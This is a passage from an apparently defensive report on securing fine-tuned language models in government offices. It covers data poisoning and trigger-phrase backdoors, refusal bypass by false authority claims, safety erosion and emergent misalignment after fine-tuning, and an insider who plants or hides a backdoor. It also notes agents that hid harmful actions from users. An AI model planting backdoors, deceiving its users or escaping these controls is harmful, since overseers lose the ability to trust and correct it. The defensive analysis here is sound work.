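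The usual training method, DP-SGD, limits how much each example can change the weights and then adds random noise. Noor and colleagues tested it with ε = 5 and extracted none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times. Limiting the changes alone, without noise, cut extraction from Llama from 64.4% to 2.2% for secrets that appeared ten times, but the attack still recovered every secret that appeared 50 times.

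Noise also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and Gemma-2-2B's fell from 87% to 74%. Guessing would give about 33%.

The formal protection weakens quickly when a secret appears in many documents, because the definition covers a change of one record. If k records contain the secret, removing it means changing all k, so the guarantee for the group uses kε instead of ε, and the allowance δ grows too. With ε = 1, one letter can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For a secret in ten letters, the limit is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which guarantees almost no protection. To bring the limit for all ten letters back to 2.7, the office would have to train with ε = 0.1 per letter, which requires much more noise.

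At 50 repetitions and ε = 5, the formal limit in Noor and colleagues' test was e²⁵⁰, too large to guarantee any useful protection. Their attacks still failed, which suggests that the method can protect exact strings better than its proof guarantees. But differential privacy allows a model to learn patterns that many records share, and the hint about the Denver closure, repeated in 300 letters, is such a pattern.

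An office could treat all documents about Lee as one record, which would protect Lee better but reduce accuracy somewhat. Grouping documents this way wouldn't protect information about the closure, because the letters concern 300 different people. Noise therefore adds protection against accidental copying, but the office still has to decide who may use the adapter.

### Teaching the model to refuse

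Another approach is to train one model on all the data and teach it to answer according to the user's role. The application adds the role to each prompt, and the model learns from examples to refuse requests that the role doesn't permit.

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 invented roles, from chief executive to junior staff. Some models only decided whether to grant a request, while others wrote the answer or refusal. Every model wrongly granted at least 18% of unauthorized requests on average, and the models that wrote answers wrongly granted between 24% and 50%.

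Users could also get past the rule by claiming to be authorized. Almheiri and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm authorized as CEO to ask this" to forbidden requests. One of the models that only decided whether to allow a request resisted 70% of these attempts, and 87% after training on similar examples. The models also accepted many malformed roles, such as "1..2" in place of "1.2". An application that takes the role from a signed token would prevent malformed roles, but the other errors would remain.

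Better models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the restricted information would still be in their weights, and only their learned behaviour would keep users from getting it. A new way of asking, or later fine-tuning, can change that behaviour. Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, a model's label is still the join of the labels on all its training data, however well it has learned to refuse.

Ordinary software therefore still has to enforce access lists. Trained refusals can help with requests that no access list covers, such as a request for help cheating on an exam.

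### When retrieval is safer

Facts that only some users may see, such as Lee's salary and disciplinary history, belong in the index, where the system can check permissions for each question.

But retrieval may not be enough to teach a model unfamiliar vocabulary. The Army's analysts turned to fine-tuning after an earlier model performed poorly on texts full of military jargon. Alabdulkareem and colleagues add that a model can't search well for something it doesn't understand at all.

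Dana's office can use both the adapter and the search. It can train the adapter on letters edited to describe invented employees, which every specialist may read. The adapter learns the style from these letters, and the search supplies the facts of each case. If the adapter leaks a training letter, Lee's colleagues see the details of an invented employee.

A small team whose members may all read the same files can choose between fine-tuning and retrieval on quality and cost, provided that nobody outside the team gets the model. For example, if 12 people hold the same compartments and share every case, all of them may use a model tuned on their full records. A new member would need access to all of the training files before using the model.

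### When a document is reclassified

Suppose an official discovers that one of the letters used to train Dana's adapter reveals an undercover employee's real employer, and classifies the letter as Secret. Removing the letter from the index is quick, but the adapter's label is now at least Secret, so it can't stay on an unclassified network, even if nobody has managed to extract the information from it.

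The office needs to do several things:

1. Stop using the adapter, and switch Dana to the base model or to an older adapter that never trained on the letter.
2. Find every other adapter, saved training copy and backup that may contain information from the letter. This is practical only if the office has kept a list of the documents behind each adapter.
3. Train a new adapter without the letter, starting from the base weights and not from the old adapter.
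4. Check whether anyone used the old adapter's answers to train another model, which could have learned the same secret from them.

Retraining can take only a few days. Ruiz and Sell trained the third version of TRACLM, which has 7 billion weights, in 26 hours on four GPUs. Preparing the training examples brought the total to nearly 72 hours. A larger model would need more computing power, but the Army updated every weight, and training only an adapter takes less. If the office had trained one adapter per compartment, it would have to replace only the adapter trained on the letter.

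Unlearning methods adjust the finished weights, instead of retraining the model, until it performs badly on the unwanted material. Roland and colleagues tested one of these methods, MaxEnt, and then fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens from the subject it was supposed to have forgotten. The model regained most of the lost ability. Their test concerned a broad subject rather than a single letter, but it shows that material can remain in the weights when a model appears to have forgotten it. An agency shouldn't use such a method to justify lowering an adapter's label.

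The label can also drop without retraining. If the only GRANITE memo behind Marcus's model is declassified, the join no longer includes GRANITE, and an official can consider opening the model to more people. Ordinary access lists also change. A specialist who loses access to one training letter should also lose access to the adapter, so the system has to check the current lists rather than those from the day of training.

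## Who may change the model: access to fine-tuning and release

An access list controls who may use an adapter, but anyone who can replace the adapter can change the answers they all get. If a member of Dana's office retrained the letter-writing adapter to leave out employees' appeal rights, every specialist's letters would lack them the next morning. The application's code, the server's settings and the network rules would be unchanged, and a reviewer who compared the old and new adapters would see only different numbers.

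Starting a training job and putting a new model into service are privileged functions that should be limited to specially authorized accounts. Agencies already restrict who may install software on a server. Retraining needs at least as much care, because it can damage a model even when the person doing it means well and the training data looks harmless.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

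A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. An attacker can plant one by data poisoning, secretly adding examples of the behaviour to the training data. Earlier researchers typically assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If that were the right measure, large models would be hard to poison, because the attacker would have to supply a huge number of documents.

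Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

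The paper's fine-tuning experiments are closer to what an agency would do. The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely affected the attack's success. The same pattern appeared when they tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The service ran these jobs, though the model is old and OpenAI may now screen training data more strictly.

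Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused harmful requests, even when the prompt contained a similar phrase. It also scored about the same on standard benchmarks as a model tuned on clean data, so an office running ordinary tests would not have detected the poisoning.

These were simple behaviours, and a more complicated one, such as altering a record only in certain cases, might take more examples. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in one set of tests, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They point out that nobody has studied well how easily an attacker could get into fine-tuning data, though an infiltrated contractor could do it. In a personnel office, it would probably be easier to poison the data through the letters that staff write. Forty specialists who contribute equally to 5,000 letters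 write 125 each, so one of them could supply a hundred poisoned letters without standing out. Adding 95,000 clean letters from other agencies would not weaken their effect much.

### Safety lost without an attacker

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo some of that training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen by accident, with harmless data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports the same effect from three ordinary datasets, one each of school mathematics problems, film reviews and computer code. After training on any of them, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B complied with more harmful requests. Adding harmful examples to the training data weakened their refusals further.

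One of several explanations, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the weights, so new training can easily override it. This would be a problem for Dana's office, because every letter in its training set fulfills a request. An adapter trained on thousands of such letters may lose some of the base model's tendency to open with a refusal, and may then write a letter threatening a whistleblower if a supervisor asks for one.

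The choice of harmless training examples also affects safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representation and found that training on them degraded safety. Two sets of letters that look equally harmless to a reader could therefore affect safety differently, so the office can't assume that this year's adapter is safe because last year's was.

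### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training on one narrow kind of bad example can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 after training models to write insecure code, and called it emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured it in Llama-3.3-70B after tuning on risky financial data. It then tried to repair the model with two versions of steering, a method that shifts a model's internal numbers as it runs.

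| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning | After steering (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% and 20.8% |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 and 60.6 |
| Score on an honesty test | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% and 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it was originally, but at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. Further tuning on good examples may not be enough either. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model tuned on a dataset of faces described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture it was shown. After extra training on harmless data, it gave a judgmental, stereotyped description instead, and the misalignment score fell from 95 to 55. An agency with a damaged adapter should normally discard it and train again from the base model.

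Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage also varies from one test question to another. They tried different training schedules on one narrow task, and none clearly improved the model's behaviour elsewhere without making it learn the task less well. The model's internal activity on a question before tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that result holds for other models, evaluators could use it to choose the questions most likely to reveal a problem.

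A personnel archive could contain this kind of narrow bad example. If one supervisor spent years refusing leave on false grounds, an adapter trained on the refusal letters would learn the supervisor's dishonesty along with the office's style. The training sets in the experiments were mostly bad examples, so the results don't show how much harm a few dozen such letters would do among thousands of honest ones.

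### What screening and tests can catch

Automated filters can remove openly harmful training examples. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* explains that harmless-looking examples that weaken safety are harder to stop because they contain nothing for a filter to detect. Attackers can also disguise harmful material. *Safety Offset Learning* cites one attack in which every training example appears innocuous on its own, and another that uses only harmless requests and bypasses defences that protect just the first words of an answer.

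A person could read a sample of the letters. If k letters out of N are poisoned, the chance that a random sample of n letters misses all of them is about

(1 − k/N)^n.

If 50 of 5,000 letters are poisoned, a reviewer must read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 50 of 100,000 are poisoned, the reviewer must read about 6,000. A larger dataset therefore means more work for the reviewer but not for the attacker. The reviewer also has to recognize the poisoned letter, which may look like any other. Software can help by listing unusual phrases that recur in one author's letters but rarely appear in anyone else's.

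Tests of the finished model are good at finding common problems. If 40% of a model's answers are misaligned, ten varied questions will produce at least one misaligned answer more than 99% of the time. If 1% are misaligned, it takes about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. But a model with a backdoor may give no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, in which case asking more of them doesn't help. Trying every two-token trigger from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take about 16 billion prompts, and the real trigger may be longer.

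Souly and colleagues leave better detection to future research. An agency has no reliable estimate of what share of poisoned or weakened models its checks would catch, so it has to control who can influence training.

### From request to release

Six controls from SP 800-53 cover most of the process. For a new adapter in Dana's office, it could run as follows.

1. The office's manager requests the adapter and states its purpose, its intended users and the results it must achieve. CM-3, configuration change control, requires the agency to review the proposed change and record the decision. In a January outline of controls for predictive AI, which covers programs that classify or forecast, NIST (2026) recommends that agencies include models, data pipelines and their settings in the system's baseline configuration. Without that step, a change board might never see a new set of weights.

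2. The information owner, who is the official responsible for the letters, approves the exact files. DoD gives data owners the job of granting permissions and overseeing how teams use their data in training, while privacy staff check whether the use is lawful. Software records a hash of each approved file. SR-4, provenance, calls for a record of where a component came from and how it has changed. If an AI model wrote some of the examples, the record should name it, because *Safety Offset Learning* cites evidence that a model can pick up behavioural traits from seemingly unrelated training data.

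3. The training job runs in an isolated environment under its own identity. This applies AC-6, least privilege, and NIST suggests giving each pipeline an account that nobody shares, limited to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. The job can read the approved letters, has no internet connection and saves the adapter in a quarantined folder. The tuner chooses the settings and submits the job but doesn't handle the finished weights. A second engineer reviews the training code, since code could add examples that the information owner never saw.

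4. A signing service records what went into the adapter and signs the record. SI-7, software and information integrity, requires checks for unauthorized changes, and DoD's guide applies it to models as well as software. The record contains

   hash(base model), hash(letters), hash(code and settings), hash(adapter).

The record should include the base model because an adapter that passed its tests on one base may behave differently on another. At this stage the signature shows only how the adapter was made, so the production server must not accept the adapter yet.

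5. A separate team tests the adapter, as AC-5, separation of duties, implies. The team puts the same questions to the old and new versions and compares their letters, their refusals and their answers on unrelated subjects. It also checks what the adapter may have memorized. The questions stay secret from the tuner, who could otherwise train the adapter to pass. If administrators later change the server to fix a security flaw, DoD wants the model tested again on the changed server.

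6. Two release officers approve the same adapter, each from their own account. CM-5(4), dual authorization, requires two people for changes that the agency designates, and both should know enough to judge what they are approving. The signing service then adds a release signature, and the production server will load the adapter.

7. The previous version stays ready in case the new one fails. DoD recommends a secure model repository and notes that containers, which package software with everything it needs to run, make it easier to go back. Any one release officer can order a rollback, because a delay could do more harm than a mistaken return to last month's letters.

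The rollback needs a list of versions that are still acceptable, and the server should check this list as well as the signature. An old adapter's signature stays valid even after somebody finds a flaw in the adapter, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. An attacker could also reinstall an adapter trained on a letter that an official has since classified.

NIST's moderate baseline includes AC-5, AC-6, CM-3 and SI-7, but not SR-4 or CM-5(4). The January outline proposes adding SR-4 for predictive AI and doesn't mention CM-5(4), although NIST describes its list as incomplete. An agency that wants two people to approve every release will probably have to add CM-5(4) itself.

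Seven steps are a lot for an engineer who wants to try a different setting, so the agency can let tuners run as many experiments as they like on approved letters, provided every resulting adapter stays in the training environment. Only an adapter that will leave that environment needs the independent tests and the two approvals.

### Who may do what

The steps work only if people can't quietly do each other's jobs. The table shows one way to divide the rights.

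| Role | Query | Read logs | Supply data | Train | Export weights | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Released model | Own history | Letters, through the information owner | No | No | No |
| Data owner | No | Record of how teams used the data | Approves each set | No | No | No |
| Tuner | Test copies | Own training jobs | No | Submits approved jobs | No | No |
| Evaluator | Test copies and released model | Test results | Test questions only | No | No | No, but can block a release |
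| Release officer | No | Release records | No | No | Approves, with a second officer | Approves, with a second officer |
| Administrator | No | System logs without prompts or answers | No | No | Moves files after approval | Maintains the release software |
| Vendor | No | Only what the agency sends | No | No | No | Offers new versions for testing |

The export column is easy to neglect because most attention goes to what enters the system. An adapter is often smaller than a gigabyte, so a person could carry it out on a phone, along with whatever it learned from the letters. If the base model is public, the thief can then run the assistant on a home computer.

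A small office can't fill every role with a different person, and some combinations are fairly harmless, such as a data owner who is also an ordinary user. An office with only one engineer could borrow evaluators from another part of the agency, which would be safer than letting the engineer test their own work.

### An insider with one role, then two

Owen is a tuner who wants to protect a friend facing discipline. He plans a backdoor that makes the assistant recommend a reprimand instead of a suspension whenever a file contains a certain phrase. The training job accepts only letters whose hashes match the approved set, so he can't add his own. He could choose settings that make the adapter worse in general, but the evaluators would probably notice. With only the tuner role, his best chance is to hide something in the training code and hope that the colleague who reviews it misses it.

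An insider in Dana's role, who only writes letters, has a less obvious way to plant the phrase. They could put it into a hundred letters over a year and wait for the office to train on them. Separating duties would not stop this, because everyone else would be doing their job honestly. The main protection is the information owner's check for phrases peculiar to one author, which might miss a phrase that sounds natural.

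Owen's position improves a great deal with a second role, and by how much depends on which one he gets.

| Owen's second role | What he could do | What could still stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Approve letters that he has poisoned | Evaluators, if they happen to test the trigger |
| Evaluator | Report good results for a bad adapter | Someone else repeating the tests |
| Release officer | Give one of the two approvals | The other officer |
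| Administrator | Replace the adapter on the server | The signature check, unless he can switch it off |

An insider who wants to plant a backdoor would benefit most from being the data owner, because the evaluators' tests would probably miss the trigger. As an evaluator, he could release an adapter with defects that any honest test would reveal. A second release officer would add almost no protection against this, because both officers would be relying on the same false report. If each had an independent 60% chance of noticing a bad adapter, together they would catch it 84% of the time, but the shared report means their chances aren't independent. At least one of them should have someone else rerun a few tests on the adapter itself.

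An administrator who can turn off the signature check can defeat all the earlier steps. Changing the setting that enforces the check, and accessing the signing key, should therefore also require two people. Trying to load an unsigned adapter after every server update would be a sensible way to test the check.

### Ways around the pipeline

User feedback can change a model without anyone requesting a change. Many assistants ask users to rate an answer or save a corrected version, and developers can use this feedback for training. With a quota of 100 letters a day, one person in Dana's office could submit 250 corrected letters in three days. Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 comes from training models from scratch, so it isn't a threshold for feedback, but it shows that a small number of contributions can affect a model.

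Feedback should be held until the information owner approves it, like any other training data. The office can also limit how many examples each person contributes to a training run. The limit should be a fixed number, since a percentage of the dataset would allow more poisoned examples as the dataset grew. If each specialist can contribute 20 examples, an insider would need 12 accomplices to reach 250 poisoned examples.

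Automatic retraining makes the problem harder to see because nobody decides to start each run. NIST's outline for predictive AI gives two examples of continually updated models. One predicts when machines need maintenance and learns from their later repairs. The other screens job applicants and learns from interviews and hires. If managers unfairly reject a group of applicants, the screening model could learn to reject that group before anyone interviews them. NIST also warns that uncontrolled updates could overload the system. Training and tests can safely run on a schedule, but two people should still approve each retrained model before anyone uses it.

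An employee can change a model's behaviour without training it by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the application adds to every request. Adding "do not mention appeal rights" would have the same effect as the bad adapter described at the start of this section and would take a few seconds. Many applications keep these instructions on a settings page that several people can edit. The agency should store them with the code, record each version and require the same two approvals for a change that affects every user.

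The same applies to the setting that links a model's public name to an exact version. Dana's application requests "letters", and whoever controls the setting can link that name to a different adapter without changing a file. The vLLM option for loading adapters into a running server could also let an administrator bypass the release process.

Vendors can change a model too. A company that hosts the base model may replace it during routine maintenance, and a support engineer may need access to a broken training job. DoD expects suppliers to meet the same security standards as the organization using the system, and expects a new review when they release new functions. An agency can ask for a fixed model version and test any replacement with its own adapter before switching. A support engineer should get an account that expires when the repair is finished and can't approve a release.

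Metadata about a customer's own models may also leave GovCloud, the government cloud of Amazon Web Services (AWS), when the customer asks AWS to investigate a problem, according to the GovCloud documentation for Amazon Bedrock. A model name like "undercover-staff-letters" would reveal the model's purpose even if the weights stayed in GovCloud, so a neutral name is safer here too.

### Tuning services in government clouds

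Fine-tuning was still less widely available than ordinary queries in government clouds in 2026, which limited how much of this pipeline an agency could rent. The vendors' documents are inconsistent in places.

| Environment | Ready-made tuning of hosted models | Other ways to train there |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Government | Microsoft's pages conflict | Azure Machine Learning |
| Google Cloud at IL4 and IL5 | Awaiting approval in July 2026 | A general training service |
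| Google's isolated cloud at IL6 | None listed in April 2026 | Notebooks, pipelines and servers with GPUs |
| AWS GovCloud | No GovCloud region listed for Bedrock | SageMaker JumpStart, for open models |
| OpenAI's government service | None | None |

Around May 2026, Microsoft listed fine-tuning among the features that its Foundry platform did not support in either Azure Government region. The list also included agents, which have since become available. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced them on September 9, along with three GPT-5.6 models, but didn't mention fine-tuning. However, a separate Microsoft table lists several Llama and Phi models as available for fine-tuning in the same two regions. An agency should try a small fine-tuning job with harmless data before relying on either page. It can also train and host its own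 models in Azure Machine Learning.

Google Cloud listed its tuning service as awaiting a decision from the Defense Information Systems Agency, apparently at both IL4 and IL5. Its general training service had no such note and appears to have been authorized already. At the Secret level, Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini models and the tools to run a training pipeline, but no tuning service. Marcus's office could probably train an open model there, though it would have to build most of the seven steps itself.

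AWS's position is the most confusing. When Amazon's Nova models came to GovCloud in March 2025, AWS (2025) said they supported fine-tuning but did not say where it would run. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only two regions, in Virginia and Oregon, both commercial. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for model copy* lists GovCloud as a region that can receive a customized Nova Lite.

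This suggests a way to tune a model in a commercial region and use it in GovCloud. The training letters would have to go to the commercial region first, so the agency would need to confirm that its authorization there covers them. It might cover letters about invented employees but not letters about real ones. The agency should also ask AWS whether the tuned model can be copied into GovCloud, because GovCloud uses separate accounts.

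A customer fine-tuning an open model can avoid the crossing. AWS News Feed's *Amazon SageMaker JumpStart is now available in the AWS GovCloud* (2024) describes a service in both GovCloud regions that can fine-tune models such as Llama and Mistral on a customer's own data and then run them. The tuned model would have to stay in SageMaker because Bedrock accepts imported models in only four regions, none of them in GovCloud, according to AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model*.

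Using a cloud platform doesn't in itself separate the duties of training and deploying a model. These platforms often come with a broad data-scientist role that lets one person do both. That is convenient for a small project, but it would give Owen nearly everything he needs. Microsoft supports custom roles in both Azure Government regions, so an agency there can put permission to submit training jobs in one role and permission to change the production endpoint in another.

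## Logging queries and privileged actions

Cloud roles can limit what Owen may do to an adapter, but investigators need a log to find out what he did. The same log should show what Dana asked the assistant, which version answered her and which files went into the prompt. Investigators would like all of this in full, but a complete log of a personnel assistant is also another copy of the personnel files, and the access lists on the original files don't protect it.

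### What agencies have to record

The main federal rule on logging changed in 2026, but many security documents still cite the old one. Civilian agencies were previously subject to Memorandum M-21-31, OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities* (2021), which graded them on the logs they kept and generally required 12 months of active storage, then 18 months of cheaper storage. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed an August 2023 deadline, according to the Government Accountability Office.

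On May 22, 2026, OMB director Russell Vought rescinded M-21-31 and issued M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*. Vought (2026) explains that keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new memo focuses on detecting attacks as they happen and reconstructing them afterwards.

*CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) describes a memo that required agencies to submit logging plans by November 18. The memo also sets a maturity scale for agency logging, from Level 0 to Level 4. Agencies must reach Level 1 by December 18, 2026, and Level 3 by early July 2027.

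M-26-14 doesn't apply to national security systems or to the systems of DoD and the intelligence agencies, so it covers Dana's assistant but not Marcus's. DoD still cites M-21-31 in its 2025 guide, but the Department's own instructions also require it to monitor AI systems. To let an AI system run unmonitored, an authorizing official must document the reasons in both the list of weaknesses and a formal exception to policy.

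The memo's minimum list covers who did what, network addresses, data read, changed or destroyed, and changes to privileges. It doesn't mention prompts or model versions. Elsewhere, the memo discusses AI as something attackers use and as a tool for analysing logs, but has no logging rules specific to AI systems. The agency therefore has to work out how the general rules apply to models, as it does for the controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*.

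| Control | What it requires | Baselines | For the personnel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-2 | Choose which events to log | All | Queries, searches, tool calls, training, releases |
| AU-3 | Record what happened, when, where, its source, its outcome and who was involved | All | The fields in the sample records below |
| AU-6 | Review the records and report findings | All | Someone reads the alerts |
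| AU-9(4) | Let only some privileged users manage logging | Moderate, high | Tuners and server administrators can't edit the log |
| AU-11 | Keep records for a set time | All | Separate periods for events and for text |
| AC-6(9) | Log the use of privileged functions | Moderate, high | Training, export, deployment and their settings |

AC-6(9) in NIST's catalogue is a single sentence, and the agency decides which privileged functions to log. Starting a training job is an obvious choice. A team could easily forget quicker ways of changing the assistant, such as editing its standing instructions or pointing the name "letters" at a different adapter. The list should also include turning off the signature check and reading a colleague's logged prompts.

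### A record of one query

Suppose Dana asks for the draft of Lee's decision letter. A useful record might contain the following.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Request and time | q-48213; December 3, 2026, 14:06:22 UTC | In what order did things happen? |
| User and source | Dana's staff ID; letters application; its network address | Whose account asked, and through which program? |
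| Access decision | Allowed; access lists read at 14:06:21 | Could Dana read these files at that moment? |
| Model | Hash of the base model; hash of adapter 7; standing instructions, version 12 | Did a faulty version write this letter? |
| Retrieved documents | Memo 5521, version 2, passages 3, 4 and 9; CUI | Which files may have shaped the answer? Who received a file that should not have been there? |
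| Tool calls | Read Lee's grade from the personnel database; succeeded | Did the assistant look up, change or send anything? |
| Output | 512 tokens; keyed hash; reference to an encrypted copy | Did the assistant write this exact text? |
| Outcome | Completed; no alert | Did a filter block or flag anything? |

The retrieved documents are especially important to log because the document store's own log may not connect them to Dana. If the search program reads every file through a service account, that log shows only that the service account opened Lee's memo. Similarly, Microsoft's data-protection product, Purview, requires a token identifying the user before it can attach its security policies to that user's AI interactions.

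Version numbers matter because documents change. If someone corrects the memo on Friday, an investigator who opens it on Monday will see text that the assistant never received.

The software that runs each tool should write the tool-call entry. In Gray Swan's contest, attackers got agents to do something harmful and hide it from the user, so an agent's summary of its work is poor evidence. CISA similarly treats the output of AI that analyses logs as derived data and wants agencies to preserve its link to the original record, according to *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026). An AI-written summary of Dana's afternoon could help an analyst find request q-48213, but it couldn't replace the record of that request.

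### A record of one training job

The signing service already hashes the ingredients of each adapter. The log adds people, times and results.

| Field | Sample entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Job and times | ft-0319; started November 9, finished November 10 | Was the job running when the intruder had access? |
| Requester and purpose | Office manager; update the leave letters | Who wanted the change, and why? |
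| Submitter | Owen's account | Who started the job? |
| Data approval | Information owner's account; November 6 | Who allowed these letters? |
| Dataset | Hash, with a list of 5,000 letters and their versions | Which adapters trained on a letter that an official later classified? |
| Base model, code and settings | Three hashes; name of the code reviewer | Can someone repeat the job? |
| Resulting weights | Hash of adapter 7 | Is this the file on the server? |
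| Evaluation | Question set 14; 3 failures in 400; evaluator's account | What did the officers know when they approved it? |
| Release | Two officers' accounts; in use from November 17 | Who put it into service, and when? |

The adapter's hash appears in both records, so the office can trace problems in either direction. If it discovers that adapter 7 leaves appeal rights out of letters, it can search for the hash to find every letter the adapter drafted. If Lee's lawyer complains about one letter, the office can use the hash to find the training data and the people who approved it.

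An agency that rents a fine-tuning service should save its own test results. When Microsoft runs safety evaluations on a customer's fine-tuned model, it logs only whether the model is deployable. That result wouldn't show how close the new adapter came to failing or whether it did worse than the previous one.

### Keeping the text without letting everyone read it

Neither sample record contains Dana's prompt. Without it, an investigator may not be able to tell whether she asked an innocent question that retrieved the wrong file or spent an hour trying to get that file. The prompt text can also reveal an instruction planted in an email.

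If the log includes the text of queries, anyone who can read it can read everything users have pasted into the assistant. That is a better reason to leave the text out than storage cost, which is no longer a strong one. At 20 kilobytes per request, a service with 100,000 queries a day would produce about 730 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. NIST suggests limiting additional audit information to what an audit explicitly needs.

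| What the log keeps | What an investigator can do | Who can read the text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Answer almost any question about a request | Every log administrator | One stolen account exposes everything |
| A hash | Check whether a known text matches | Nobody | Nobody can recover an unknown text |
| Redacted text | See patterns and many attacks | Log administrators, without the removed details | Software misses indirect descriptions |
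| Encrypted text with split access | Read a chosen request | Investigators, after two approvals | Searching is difficult, and losing the key loses the text |

Hashing a logged answer doesn't always keep it private. If the answer consists of a known sentence and a Social Security number, there are fewer than a billion possibilities, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret that the log's readers don't have. It still can't be used to trace edited documents, because moving a single comma changes the hash completely.

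Redaction software can remove the name "Lee" but leave "the only analyst in Denver whom we suspended this year", which still identifies the person. It can also remove evidence an investigator needs, such as an attacker's web address, by misclassifying it as personal data.

Encryption with split access takes more work to set up, but suits the personnel office better:

1. The application checks the prompt and answer for attacks while they are still in memory, and writes the result in the ordinary record.
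2. It encrypts the text with a new key for that request.
3. It locks the new key with the public key of a secure device, called the vault, and deletes its own unlocked copy.
4. An investigator asks the vault for one request by its number.
5. A security officer and a privacy officer both approve. The vault decrypts that request alone and logs that it did so.

The office can enforce the two approvals mathematically by splitting the vault's private key k into two parts:

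a is a random string, and b = k ⊕ a,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The security officer holds a and the privacy officer holds b. Each part alone looks random and reveals nothing about k, but a ⊕ b gives k back. The officers should combine them only inside the vault, because anyone who copied the whole key could open every record.

This arrangement fits M-26-14 fairly well. The memo calls data "searchable" if defenders can use it immediately and "retrievable" if it first needs some preparation. The ordinary records would be searchable and the encrypted text retrievable. After a suspected compromise, agencies must give logs to CISA and the FBI on request, as far as the law allows. Keeping the text separate lets the office hand over the records at once and decide more carefully whose conversations to send.

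On Marcus's network, a full-text log takes the join of the labels on every request in it. After a few weeks, only someone cleared for every compartment the office uses could administer the log. Encrypting each compartment's text separately avoids this, but the ordinary records still need review because a document's title alone may be Secret.

### Stopping people from editing the log

CISA wants agencies to treat logging systems as "a security-critical capability", partly because an attacker who controls them can corrupt the evidence. Owen could more easily hide a bad training job if he could delete record ft-0319. AU-9(4) keeps ordinary server administrators out of the log, but someone still needs access to manage it.

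A hash chain makes that person's changes visible. Each entry's hash covers the previous hash as well as the new record:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

If someone deletes record 500, the hash stored with record 501 no longer matches. An administrator could recalculate every later hash, so the server should send the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes. After that, nobody can rewrite the earlier records unnoticed without controlling both systems.

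NIST requires a physically separate log store and cryptographic protection only in the high baseline, so the moderate baseline, which applies to the personnel assistant, includes neither. M-26-14 partly addresses this by requiring regular hashing at Level 3. Level 4, which has no deadline, adds access that expires after each use and two approvals for disposing of old logs.

### How long to keep it

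M-26-14 requires agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Level 3 of its maturity scale requires only three months of searchable logs. An agency should plan for six months because that is the memo's stated minimum.

Vought also warns that an agency that meets these periods must still follow its records schedules, the legally binding rules on when it may destroy records. In 2023, the National Archives set a government-wide period of 30 months for cybersecurity event logs, the same total as the M-21-31 memo. OMB has since withdrawn that memo, so the agency's records officer should confirm the current period before anyone sets logs to be deleted automatically after a year.

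The office must decide separately whether to keep the conversations, since whether information is a record under the Federal Records Act depends on what it documents rather than which program stored it. Lee's signed letter goes into the disciplinary file, and the office may not need to keep every draft. But if Dana used the assistant to weigh a two-week suspension against a four-week one, and only the conversation explains her choice, the office may have to keep it with the file. If Lee sues, the office must also suspend automatic deletion of anything relevant.

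Encryption makes it easier to delete a conversation, because DoD treats destroying the encryption keys for cloud data as destroying the data. If the office encrypts each request with its own key and stores the encrypted keys apart from the text, it can destroy one request's key and make that text unreadable, including in old backups.

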